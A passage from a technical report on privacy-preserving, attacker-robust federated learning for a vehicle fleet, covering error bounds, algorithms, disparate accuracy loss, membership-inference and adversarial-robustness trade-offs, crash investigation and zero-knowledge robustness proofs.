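In their setting, the server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the clients' data. Each of the $n$ clients holds $m$ records, up to $f$ clients are attackers, and the privacy is item-level. It covers the whole training run, whereas the 2021 analysis set ε for each step. The error is the gap between the final model's training error and the lowest one possible on the honest clients' data. Allouah and colleagues proved that, up to constants and logarithms, every algorithm has a worst-case error of at least

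$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2} \;+\; \frac{f\,G^2}{n}$$

The error added by privacy noise, $d/(\varepsilon^2 n m^2)$, remains even if every client is honest. It grows with the number of weights $d$, because each weight needs noise, and falls as the number of clients $n$ rises, because their noise partly cancels. It also falls in proportion to $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the number of records per client, because each record has less influence on a client's average when the client has more records, so less noise can hide it.

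The interaction term, $f/(\varepsilon^2 n m^2)$, arises only when the algorithm must be both private and robust. Adding records per client reduces it, but adding clients does not if the share of attackers stays the same. The remaining term, $f\,G^2/n$, is the heterogeneity floor, which is present in robust averaging even without privacy.

The hidden constants make absolute values meaningless, but ratios still indicate scale. The interaction cost divided by the privacy cost is $f/d$. Some robust rules can do worse. Allouah and colleagues' upper bounds for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians are larger by a factor of $d$, which makes the ratio $f$.

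| Case | $f$ | $d$ | Interaction cost relative to privacy cost, at best | With the upper bound for medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized model, few attackers | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 times |
| Distress estimator, 1,000 cars, 10% hostile | 100 | 100 | About equal | 100 times |
| Distress estimator, 100,000 cars, 10% hostile | 10,000 | 100 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Perception network, 100,000 cars, 10% hostile | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 times |

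The interaction between privacy noise and robust averaging therefore matters most for a small model in a large fleet. This is partly because privacy noise alone adds so little error there, as the noise from 100,000 cars nearly cancels when averaged.

The privacy and interaction penalties are much larger for user-level privacy against a curious server, because all of a car's data then count as one record ($m = 1$). If each car holds 10,000 readings, both penalties rise by a factor of 100 million.

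### Where the bound comes from

The proof of how much error privacy adds runs the algorithm on $n$ clients that all hold the same dataset. The algorithm queries this dataset $n$ times, so the privacy loss rises from ε to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Earlier work showed that an average of $m$ records with this privacy loss must have an error of at least about $d/(\varepsilon^2 n m^2)$.

This step works only if $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ is still small, so the theorem requires

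$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}}$$

For 1,000 cars with 10,000 records each, ε would have to be below 0.002, which is far stricter than a manufacturer is likely to choose. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof removes this condition and weakens the privacy term only by a logarithmic factor. The interaction term holds without this condition for any ε below 1, provided δ is in a suitable range.

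Allouah and colleagues derive the interaction term from a case in which one client holds a secret dataset, $f$ clients hold only the value −1 and the others hold only +1. The server does not know which clients are honest, so a robust algorithm has to be accurate for every group of $n-f$ clients that might be. They show that its output must then also reveal the secret dataset's average, with an error at most about $(n-f)/(f+1)$ times the algorithm's own. But under the privacy requirement, no one can learn that average with an error below about $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the algorithm's error must therefore be at least about 11/90, or 12%, of $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$.

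### An algorithm that reaches the bound

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. In each step:

1. Each client picks a few records at random, computes a gradient for each, clips the gradients and averages them.
2. It adds Gaussian noise.
3. It mixes the result into a running average of its earlier noisy gradients, called momentum, and sends this average to the server.
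4. The server averages the $n-f$ updates with the least spread, using the subset rule described earlier, and adjusts the model.

More steps mean more releases, so the noise variance must grow in proportion to the number of steps. Momentum and shrinking step sizes reduce the effect of the noise in the same proportion, so long training does not increase the final error.

The subset rule avoids the extra factor of $d$ because it measures spread only in the direction where the updates vary most. With 100 honest cars and 1,000 weights, the noise has a total variance of $1{,}000\,s^2$, but its variance in that direction is only about $17\,s^2$. An attacker who pushes in one direction has only this smaller variance to hide in. However, the rule's computing time grows exponentially with the number of attackers, which makes it too slow for a fleet.

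The proof of a matching error also requires the training problem to be strongly convex, which means, roughly, that the error function is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Fitting the output weights of an echo state network by ridge regression meets this requirement, but training a perception network does not.

Allouah and colleagues tried the algorithm on the same phishing task with seven clients, three of them attackers. Under most of the four attacks tested, it reached about 80% accuracy at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and about 75% at ε = 0.19. A faster filtering rule performed similarly. These results are much more encouraging than those of the 2021 experiment, although the model is tiny and the privacy guarantee covers only single records.

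### When privacy makes a method robust

A trusted server can read the exact updates, apply its robust rule and add noise only to the result. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, proved that privacy can even provide robustness in this setting. Suppose a private method gives a good answer except with probability β, and an attacker then replaces $k$ of the contributions. Each replacement multiplies the probability of a bad answer by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds at most δ, so

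$$\Pr[\text{bad answer}] \le e^{\varepsilon k}\,(\beta + k\delta)$$

With ε = 1, β = $10^{-6}$ and δ = 0, the probability of a bad answer is at most 0.015% after five replacements and 2.2% after ten. After 14 replacements, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Protecting against a fixed percentage of a large fleet therefore requires an extremely small β and a far smaller δ than usual.

Some simple methods achieve this. Suppose 100,000 cars each send a number between 0 and 1, and the server publishes the average with Laplace noise, which gives δ = 0. At ε = 1, the published value is off by more than 0.1 with probability $e^{-10{,}000}$. By the formula, it stays within 0.1 of the original average even if 5,000 cars lie, except with probability $e^{-5{,}000}$. This makes sense because 5,000 cars can move the average by at most 0.05. Privacy and robustness both require that no single contribution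 has much influence, and here the limited range of the numbers ensures this.

Georgiev and Hopkins point out that methods with the best possible trade-off between privacy and accuracy often have a small enough β. Engineers cannot make β small enough by running a less reliable method many times, because every run leaks more data. The connection can also mean that private methods need more samples. In one statistical test on $d$ measurements, robustness raises the number of samples needed from the order of $d$ to the order of $d^2$, so a private test reliable enough to be robust also needs on the order of $d^2$ samples.

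### User-level privacy with a trusted server

The fleet needs user-level privacy, and its drivers differ. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied this case with a trusted server. They measure error by the squared length of the average honest gradient at the final model, which is zero at an optimum. Up to constants, no algorithm can guarantee less than

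$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \Big(1+\frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

The interaction between privacy noise and robust averaging contributes the factor $1 + f/n$, which is always below 1.5 because attackers must be a minority. The formula does not include the number of records per car, because in the worst case all of a car's records are identical and a thousand contain no more information than one. In practice, more driving can still help if it makes the cars' averages more alike, because that reduces $G$.

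Dividing the privacy part by the heterogeneity floor removes $G$. For 1,000 cars, 100 of them hostile, with ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the privacy part is about 2% of the floor for the distress estimator and about 1,600 times the floor for a perception network with 10 million weights. With 100,000 cars, the same share of attackers and δ = $10^{-7}$, the network's privacy part falls to about a fifth of the floor. These figures are rough because of the hidden constants, but they suggest that a small fleet cannot train a large network this way.

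Xiang and colleagues propose ByzULDP, which uses momentum both in the cars and on the server. Before the server applies a trimmed mean, it mixes each car's update with the previous published result, for example 15% new update and 85% old result. With these weights, one car can change the outcome only 15% as much, so the server can add 85% less noise. Reusing the old result does not weaken privacy, because it already contains noise. Without the mixing, the proven bound on the error would grow with the length of training.

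For strongly convex problems, the algorithm's error matches the lower bound in its dependence on $d$, $n$ and ε if the attackers are a fixed share of the clients. For other problems a gap remains, because the error term due to privacy appears under a square root, which makes a small term larger.

### Why these results are compatible

With a curious server, the robust rule runs on updates that already contain noise, so attackers can hide in the noise and the interaction can be large. With a trusted server, the rule runs on exact updates. Attackers can then hide only in the real differences between drivers, so the interaction increases the privacy part by at most half.

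The theorem by Georgiev and Hopkins also holds when drivers differ, but its premise becomes harder to satisfy. By the theorem, a private method that had error below the heterogeneity floor and failed rarely enough would also be robust with that same error. No robust method can have error below the floor, so no such private method can exist, and the theorem can't be used to get below the floor.

A manufacturer could try to imitate a trusted server with the two-server or committee methods described earlier, adding noise only at the end. Another algorithm, CAFCOR, gives user-level privacy without a trusted server by having clients add noise that partly cancels out between them. According to Xiang and colleagues, the interaction term in CAFCOR's bound is about $n$ times the one in their bound.

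### Experiments with noise and attackers

Xiang and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using 1,000 clients, 250 of them attackers. Each client held only two of the ten classes. Without privacy noise, the trimmed mean with server momentum classified 83 to 89% of the digits and 71 to 75% of the clothing correctly, depending on the attack. With user-level privacy, it was more accurate under attack than all the other methods, but its accuracy fell as ε decreased. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians no longer reached a useful accuracy, and centred clipping was the only other rule tried in ByzULDP that still reached one.

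The medians fail because a trusted server must add enough noise to hide the largest change one client could cause. If half of the clients send −1 and half send 1, one client can move the median from −1 to 1 but can move the average of 1,000 clients by only 0.002, so the median may need up to 1,000 times as much noise as the average. The trimmed mean needs only about 2.2 times as much noise as the average when 25% of clients are attackers, according to Xiang and colleagues' formula. Removing the server momentum reduced the performance of some methods by more than 30 percentage points.

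*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) reports a smaller test in which the combination failed. Twenty clients, five of them attackers, trained a classifier on artificial data meant to resemble fraud detection. Each client added noise before the server took a trimmed mean. The F1 score in the table combines the share of rare cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

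| Method | Accuracy | F1 score for the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Average with noise | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with noise | 65.1% | 0.119 |

About 70% of the data belong to the most common class, so a program that always predicted that class would be more accurate than the combined method. Nayak also reports that the combined method's advantage over noise alone narrowed once ε fell below about 10.

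The privacy in this test was probably much weaker than the ε of about 9 that Nayak's approximate formula gives for the settings in the table. That value assumes that each client takes part in one round out of twenty. In the published algorithm, all clients take part in every round, and the same formula then gives about 190. The test is weak evidence about the exact point of failure, because the data are artificial and the privacy accounting is loose, but it suggests that a group of 20 vehicles could lose most of the benefit of robust averaging at noise levels well below those needed for meaningful privacy.

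### From training error to following distance

Most of these guarantees assume that gradients never exceed a fixed length, so that clipping does not distort them. That assumption fails even for squared error, whose gradient grows without limit as the weight moves away from its best value. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, removed the assumption with Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, an algorithm that combines robust averaging, two kinds of momentum and a modified form of clipping. It provides item-level privacy against a curious server, and the proof covers non-convex models such as neural networks. Islamov and colleagues also point out that an earlier guarantee contradicts the lower bound, because its proof assumed that all honest clients' momentum came from the same distribution.

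For a non-convex model, the guarantees concern only the norm of the gradient. A small norm means that training has nearly converged, possibly to a poor model. A perception network could therefore satisfy the theorem and still misjudge distances.

None of these bounds rules out a backdoor, because they limit only average error. A backdoor that changes the distress score by 1 on one reading in 100,000 adds only 0.00001 to the mean squared error, so an attacker could plant it without violating any of the guarantees.

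Even without a backdoor, a low average error can include rare errors large enough to matter on the road. A distress estimator with a mean squared error of 0.01 could be wrong by 0.1 on every reading, or wrong by 1 on one reading in a hundred and correct on the rest. If following distances range from 45 to 75 metres, as before, the first estimator never puts the distance off by more than 3 metres, while the second sometimes puts it off by 30, although the safety filter still enforces the minimum gap.

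## Where privacy limits what safety engineers can learn and prove

The bounds on average error give little information about rare hazards, which matter most for safety. The definition of differential privacy limits what can be learned about these hazards, whatever algorithm the manufacturer uses.

### A lesson that only one car knows

Suppose exactly one car in the fleet has met a certain hazard, like the car on the icy road. Let $S$ be the set of all models that handle this hazard well. If the fleet trains without that car, the result lands in $S$ with a probability of, say, 10%, because other cars' data happen to be similar enough. With user-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the probability with the car is at most

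$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{1} \times 0.10 \approx 0.27$$

So at least 73% of training runs fail to produce a model that handles the hazard, however clear the car's data are. A bigger network or fleet does not change this. If the model reliably handled the hazard only when that car took part, anyone could test the model on the hazard and find out whether the car had contributed, which user-level privacy must prevent.

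The cap rises quickly with the number of cars that have met the hazard. For two cars it is 74%, and for three the formula gives 2.0, which is no limit at all. (Applying the definition to the failures instead still gives a cap of 96% for three cars, but this hardly matters.)

A real mechanism may be stricter than its stated ε implies. For one release with a sensitivity of 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4.8, the cap for $k$ cars is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.1) + k/4.8)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cap is 14% for one car and about 25% for three, and it first exceeds 90% at 13 cars.

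The cap depends on the argument's assumptions. If data from wet roads already give the fleet an 80% chance of handling ice, the cap is 93%, which nobody would notice. The simple formula no longer sets a limit when ε is 2.3 or more, and researchers often accept ε values close to 10. Under item-level privacy, three recordings from the same car are enough to lift the cap, but the driver then has little protection.

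Georgiev and Hopkins showed that the same inequality also limits attackers. If it prevents a car from reliably teaching the fleet about ice, it also prevents that car from reliably teaching the fleet a backdoor. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses private training in this way to guarantee an image classifier's accuracy when someone has changed a limited number of training records.

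### Ways around the limit

Engineers can simulate a known hazard or reproduce it on a test track. The resulting data describe no customer, so they need no privacy noise. This works well for ice but not for a hazard that nobody has thought of, such as a new type of trailer that reflects the radar beam sideways.

A differentially private count can help find such hazards. Each car reports 1 if its sensors disagreed in some listed way, and the server adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the total, which gives ε = 1. If engineers investigate whenever the result is at least 7, they will investigate needlessly about once in 2,200 counts when no car is affected, and they will detect ten affected cars about 98% of the time. They will detect a single affected car only about once in 800 counts, so the one-car limit still applies.

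The manufacturer can also ask the driver for the recording. The car detects the unusual event by itself, and nothing leaves it unless the driver agrees. This is probably the best option for a hazard that only one car has encountered. However, consent has to be voluntary, drivers may refuse when the recording shows their own mistake, and a camera also records people who were not asked for consent.

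A third option is to apply differential privacy only to the personalised part. In the example fleet, the manufacturer could train the controller and the perception network on data from paid test drivers and use customers' data only for the distress estimator. The one-car limit then affects only the estimator. An occupant with an unusual heart rhythm may get a worse ride, but the safety filter doesn't depend on the estimator's score. The car can also adapt the estimator to this occupant locally, since differential privacy limits only what leaves the car.

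### Rare groups lose the most accuracy

Differentially private training can reduce accuracy on rare groups even where the definition of differential privacy would allow perfect accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, the classifier recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With item-level privacy at ε = 6.2, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

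Clipping and noise together caused the loss of accuracy on 8s. With either one alone, that accuracy was 93%. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so their gradients mattered a lot. Late in training, these gradients still had an average length of about 110, and clipping cut each image's gradient to at most 1. The noise was almost as large as the clipped gradients, and a batch contained too few 8s to average it out.

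Showing the rare images more often is not an easy fix, because if a car's data count ten times, they can change the result ten times as much, and the noise must grow to match. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, and longer training did not narrow it.

Factors other than rarity also affect how private training changes a group's accuracy. In a test on nature photographs, the private model did much worse on most of the small classes but still recognised reptiles well, although they were fairly rare. In a federated test with 80,000 Reddit users, private training reduced accuracy for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and raised it for people with extremely small vocabularies, because the model had learned to predict the most common words. A private distress estimator's estimates might similarly drift towards those that suit the average occupant.

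*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a more general reason. If data contain many rare subgroups, a model has to memorise single examples to do well on them, but privacy limits memorisation. In one calculated example with 50,000 samples from 5,000 subgroups, a limit on memorisation roughly comparable to ε = 1.8 raised the error by 1.5 percentage points. In another, the error rose more than twice as much for the smaller of two populations.

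Researchers have since tried to correct the imbalance, for instance in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), and to explain it. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved bounds on the error of a small image network trained with privacy noise. In their upper bound, the part due to privacy is proportional to

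$$\frac{\sigma}{\gamma \,\|u\|\,\Lambda}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise, $\gamma$ the group's share of the data, $\|u\|$ the strength of the feature that identifies the group, and $\Lambda$ a factor for clipping. All else being equal, this part is 50 times larger for a group with 1% of the data than for one with 50%. The proof covers a simplified network and artificial data with two patches per image.

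The most popular remedy is to train on public data first and use private data only for fine-tuning. Xu and Chen report that earlier work improved accuracy by 30% this way, but show that the benefit shrinks as the two datasets' features diverge. Public photographs of dry roads may therefore be of little help with hazards that look very different, which are the ones the fleet most needs to learn.

### Robust training can expose the training data

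Engineers may want a perception network whose classification doesn't change when someone slightly alters the image. The usual method, adversarial training, alters each training image in the way most likely to cause a misclassification and trains the network to classify it correctly. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial training makes membership inference easier.

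An attacker can alter an image adversarially and guess that it was in the training set if the network remains confident. On a standard set of small photographs, the best attack on an ordinary network was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On an adversarially trained network, it was right 75.7% of the time, because that network withstood alterations to 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones.

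The leak grew with the strength of the protection. Training against changes of 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps gave attack accuracies of 66.5%, 72.4% and 75.7%. All six training methods that Song and colleagues tested increased the leak. Three were designed to make networks verifiable, so a manufacturer that trains its network for easier proofs may have the same problem. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists this leak among the threats to vehicle cameras.

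It is less clear whether every robust model leaks more. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) asks whether some robust models are also more private. Recent work on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs typical training images from the trained model, has not settled this. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes privacy to features that are easy to disturb, which would mean that gaining robustness requires losing privacy. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) notes that adversarially trained models had leaked far less than this theory predicts. It also warns that measuring little leakage may only mean that the attack failed.

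Differential privacy avoids this uncertainty because it limits every attack. With item-level privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no membership attack can be right more than 73% of the time when half of the images tested come from the training set. However, private training can make a network easier to fool.

### Private training can make a network easier to fool

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) attacked digit classifiers with small changes to the images. One attack, which needs only the network's answers, fooled a network trained without privacy on 19.1% of images. For networks trained privately with added noise, the rate ranged from 21.6% to 98.3%.

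The settings affected the attack's success more than the level of privacy did. Two of the networks had the same ratio of noise to clipping limit, and therefore the same ε, but the attack succeeded 21.6% of the time with a clipping limit of 1 and 86.9% with a limit of 10.

Some of the weakest networks looked robust under another test, an attack that follows the network's gradient to find a harmful change. Beyond a certain point, this attack stopped making progress because many of the gradients were zero and the others were extremely large, which left it without a useful direction. This effect is called gradient masking. The attack that ignores gradients still fooled the same networks on more than 90% of images, so engineers should test a private network with both kinds of attack.

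*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) defends the opposite view, that private training can produce robust networks. The best evidence for a compromise comes from Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, who combined private training with randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the next $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

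$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $r$ is 0.32. The computer can only estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

This works only if the network is trained on noisy images. Wu and colleagues made several noisy copies of each training image and averaged their gradients before clipping. The image and its copies then count as one contribution, so the copies cause no additional privacy loss. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, and the percentage whose correct classification is also certified up to $r = 0.25$. The private networks have item-level privacy with ε = 3.

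| Training | Photographs, correct | Photographs, certified | Digits, correct | Digits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 9.5 | 99.1 | 83.6 |
| Private | 89.7 | 3.3 | 98.1 | 88.3 |
| Private, with noisy copies | 87.6 | 41.8 | 98.1 | 95.7 |
| Private, with adversarial copies | 87.9 | 44.3 | 98.1 | 96.0 |

Privacy and certified robustness are therefore compatible, but 44% is far too low for a car. The certified change is also tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.25 is about one brightness step in every colour value of these small photographs. The photograph network had also trained on a large public dataset first. The comparison includes no network trained on noisy copies without privacy, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduced robustness.

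### Finding the cause of a crash

Suppose a car in the fleet hits the vehicle ahead the morning after an update to the distress estimator, and the manufacturer has to find out whether the update caused the crash. Privacy rules and techniques remove or hide many of the records it needs. The cars delete their recordings after adding them to their totals, secure aggregation hides each car's totals from the server, and drivers can ask for the rest to be deleted.

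The car's event data recorder is the most useful source. EU law requires one in new cars, and it typically stores a few seconds of speed, braking and safety system activity around a collision. The manufacturer could extend it to store the learned components' inputs and outputs and a hash of each installed version. Engineers could then run the previous version on the same inputs.

For example, suppose the new estimator gave a score of 0.1 before the crash and the old one would have given 0.2. If the following distance rises with the score from 45 to 75 metres, the new version kept 48 metres and the old one would have kept 51. Both cars were driving at 30 m/s, and the lead car braked at 8 m/s². The recorder shows that the rear car's worn tyres allowed only 5.3 m/s² of braking instead of the assumed 6. By the earlier formula, the rear car needed a gap of about 50 metres in the worst case. The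 worn tyres were a cause, but the old version might still have avoided the crash, even though the update changed the score by only 0.1 and passed its nightly check.

Engineers can find this out without any training data by replaying a recording from the car. But five seconds of recording is too short, because following distances change slowly and the echo state network needs earlier readings to rebuild its internal state. A buffer of several minutes would be long enough, and if the car constantly overwrote it and saved it only after a collision, nothing from ordinary drives would be kept. The replay is exact only until the two versions would have acted differently. After that, engineers have to simulate how the following distance would have changed.

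The recorder does not show why the update lowered the score. To help find out, the manufacturer could keep the commitments that cars attach to their hidden updates. Each car would keep the 5,150 numbers in each of its own updates and a short seed for the masks, which takes about 7.5 megabytes per car for a year of nightly updates. After a crash, the manufacturer could ask some drivers to reveal their updates and check them against the commitments.

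A commitment can show what a car sent, but not whether its sensor readings were true. If a dishonest owner deletes the evidence, the commitment proves only that the car took part. An honest driver who reveals an update may also reveal heart-rate data.

Another approach is unlearning, which removes a contribution from a finished model. It can satisfy a deletion request or test whether a suspicious group of cars caused the change. Unlearning is exact for the distress estimator. In the earlier example of two cars, the fleet's totals of 16 and 14 gave a slope of 1.14. Subtracting car B's 9 and 9 leaves 7 and 5, which gives a slope of 1.4, the same as if car B had never taken part. Car B has to supply its numbers, and a commitment prevents it from supplying false ones.

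The totals before and after unlearning reveal car B's contribution, as do any two totals that differ by one car. The manufacturer should therefore remove several cars at once, mask their contributions, and count the new model as a further release in the privacy calculation. Large networks have no such sums to subtract from, so the reliable method is to retrain without the deleted data, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods leave doubt about what remains in the weights.

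After unlearning, the manufacturer must verify the model again. The estimator needs only its usual weight check, but a perception network needs new tests and perhaps new proofs, and it may have lost safety-relevant behavior it learned from the deleted data. The manufacturer must also keep a copy of the version that was in the car to preserve the evidence. Keeping this copy is probably lawful because the GDPR allows exceptions to deletion for legal obligations and legal claims, but these exceptions don't help if the data has already been deleted.

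Monitoring the whole fleet is much easier to reconcile with privacy. Suppose 100,000 cars each report how often the safety filter intervened that week, with each car's count capped at ten, and the total is usually 14,000. Keeping ε = 1 for a year with δ = $10^{-7}$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about $10 \times 5.7 \times \sqrt{52}$, or 410. A rise of 10%, or 1,400 interventions, would usually be visible, but a weekly total cannot show which of seven nightly updates caused it.

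### Proving a property of a hidden model

An investigator or regulator may want to check the model, while the manufacturer wants to keep the weights secret to protect its investment and because they can reveal training data. The zero-knowledge proofs that cars can attach to their updates can also verify properties of whole models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) covers proofs that someone trained, tested or ran a model as claimed. After a crash, a proof of training could show that the installed estimator came from the committed updates.

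Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove local robustness in this way. Their system, PANDA, uses the straight-line bounds that ordinary verifiers pass from layer to layer:

1. The manufacturer computes the bounds openly on its own machine.
2. It commits to the weights and to every intermediate bound.
3. It proves that each bound follows correctly from the one before.
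4. The regulator checks the proof against the commitments and never sees the weights.

This is fast because the proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid, without repeating the search for good ones. Checking the two ends of the interval is enough for the upper line on a ReLU, and four points are enough for smooth S-shaped functions.

The largest network tested has 2.9 million parameters and classifies handwritten digits. With ReLU neurons, generating a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core, and the 17-megabyte proof took about 10 seconds to check. Computing the same bounds without secrecy took 0.44 seconds. FairProof, an earlier system that Zhong and colleagues use for comparison, handled networks of only about 100 parameters because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

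Each of these proofs covers only inputs near a single point, but a cruise controller needs proofs for its whole range of gaps and speeds. Proofs for the most similar network tested, a lunar lander controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took 37 seconds each. If dividing each of four inputs into ten ranges were enough, the 10,000 proofs would take about four days to generate on one core and four hours to check. Proofs for the 3.4 million regions in the earlier rounding calculation would take four years to generate on one core and fill 17 terabytes.

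The regulator still has to take several things on trust:

- **The arithmetic.** The proof is about a version of the calculation with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues found only small differences from the exact calculation on most networks, but they have not proved that these differences are harmless. They cite another new system, Azkaban, that does account for rounding, with slower and larger proofs.
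- **The secrecy.** The measured software used simpler components that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the hiding versions would take longer only by a small constant factor. The network's architecture is public in any case.
- **The property.** Someone has to choose the inputs and the size of the changes, and the proof has the same gaps as any other proof of local robustness.
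- **The installed model.** The proof concerns the weights behind the commitment. Remote attestation has to show that the car runs these weights, and the regulator then depends on the car's hardware keys.

Weights are also harder to keep secret in a car than on a company's server, because every car sold contains a copy. An owner who extracts the weights can run an ordinary verifier on them and attack them to learn about the drivers in the training data. The zero-knowledge proof hides the weights only from people who cannot read a car's memory.
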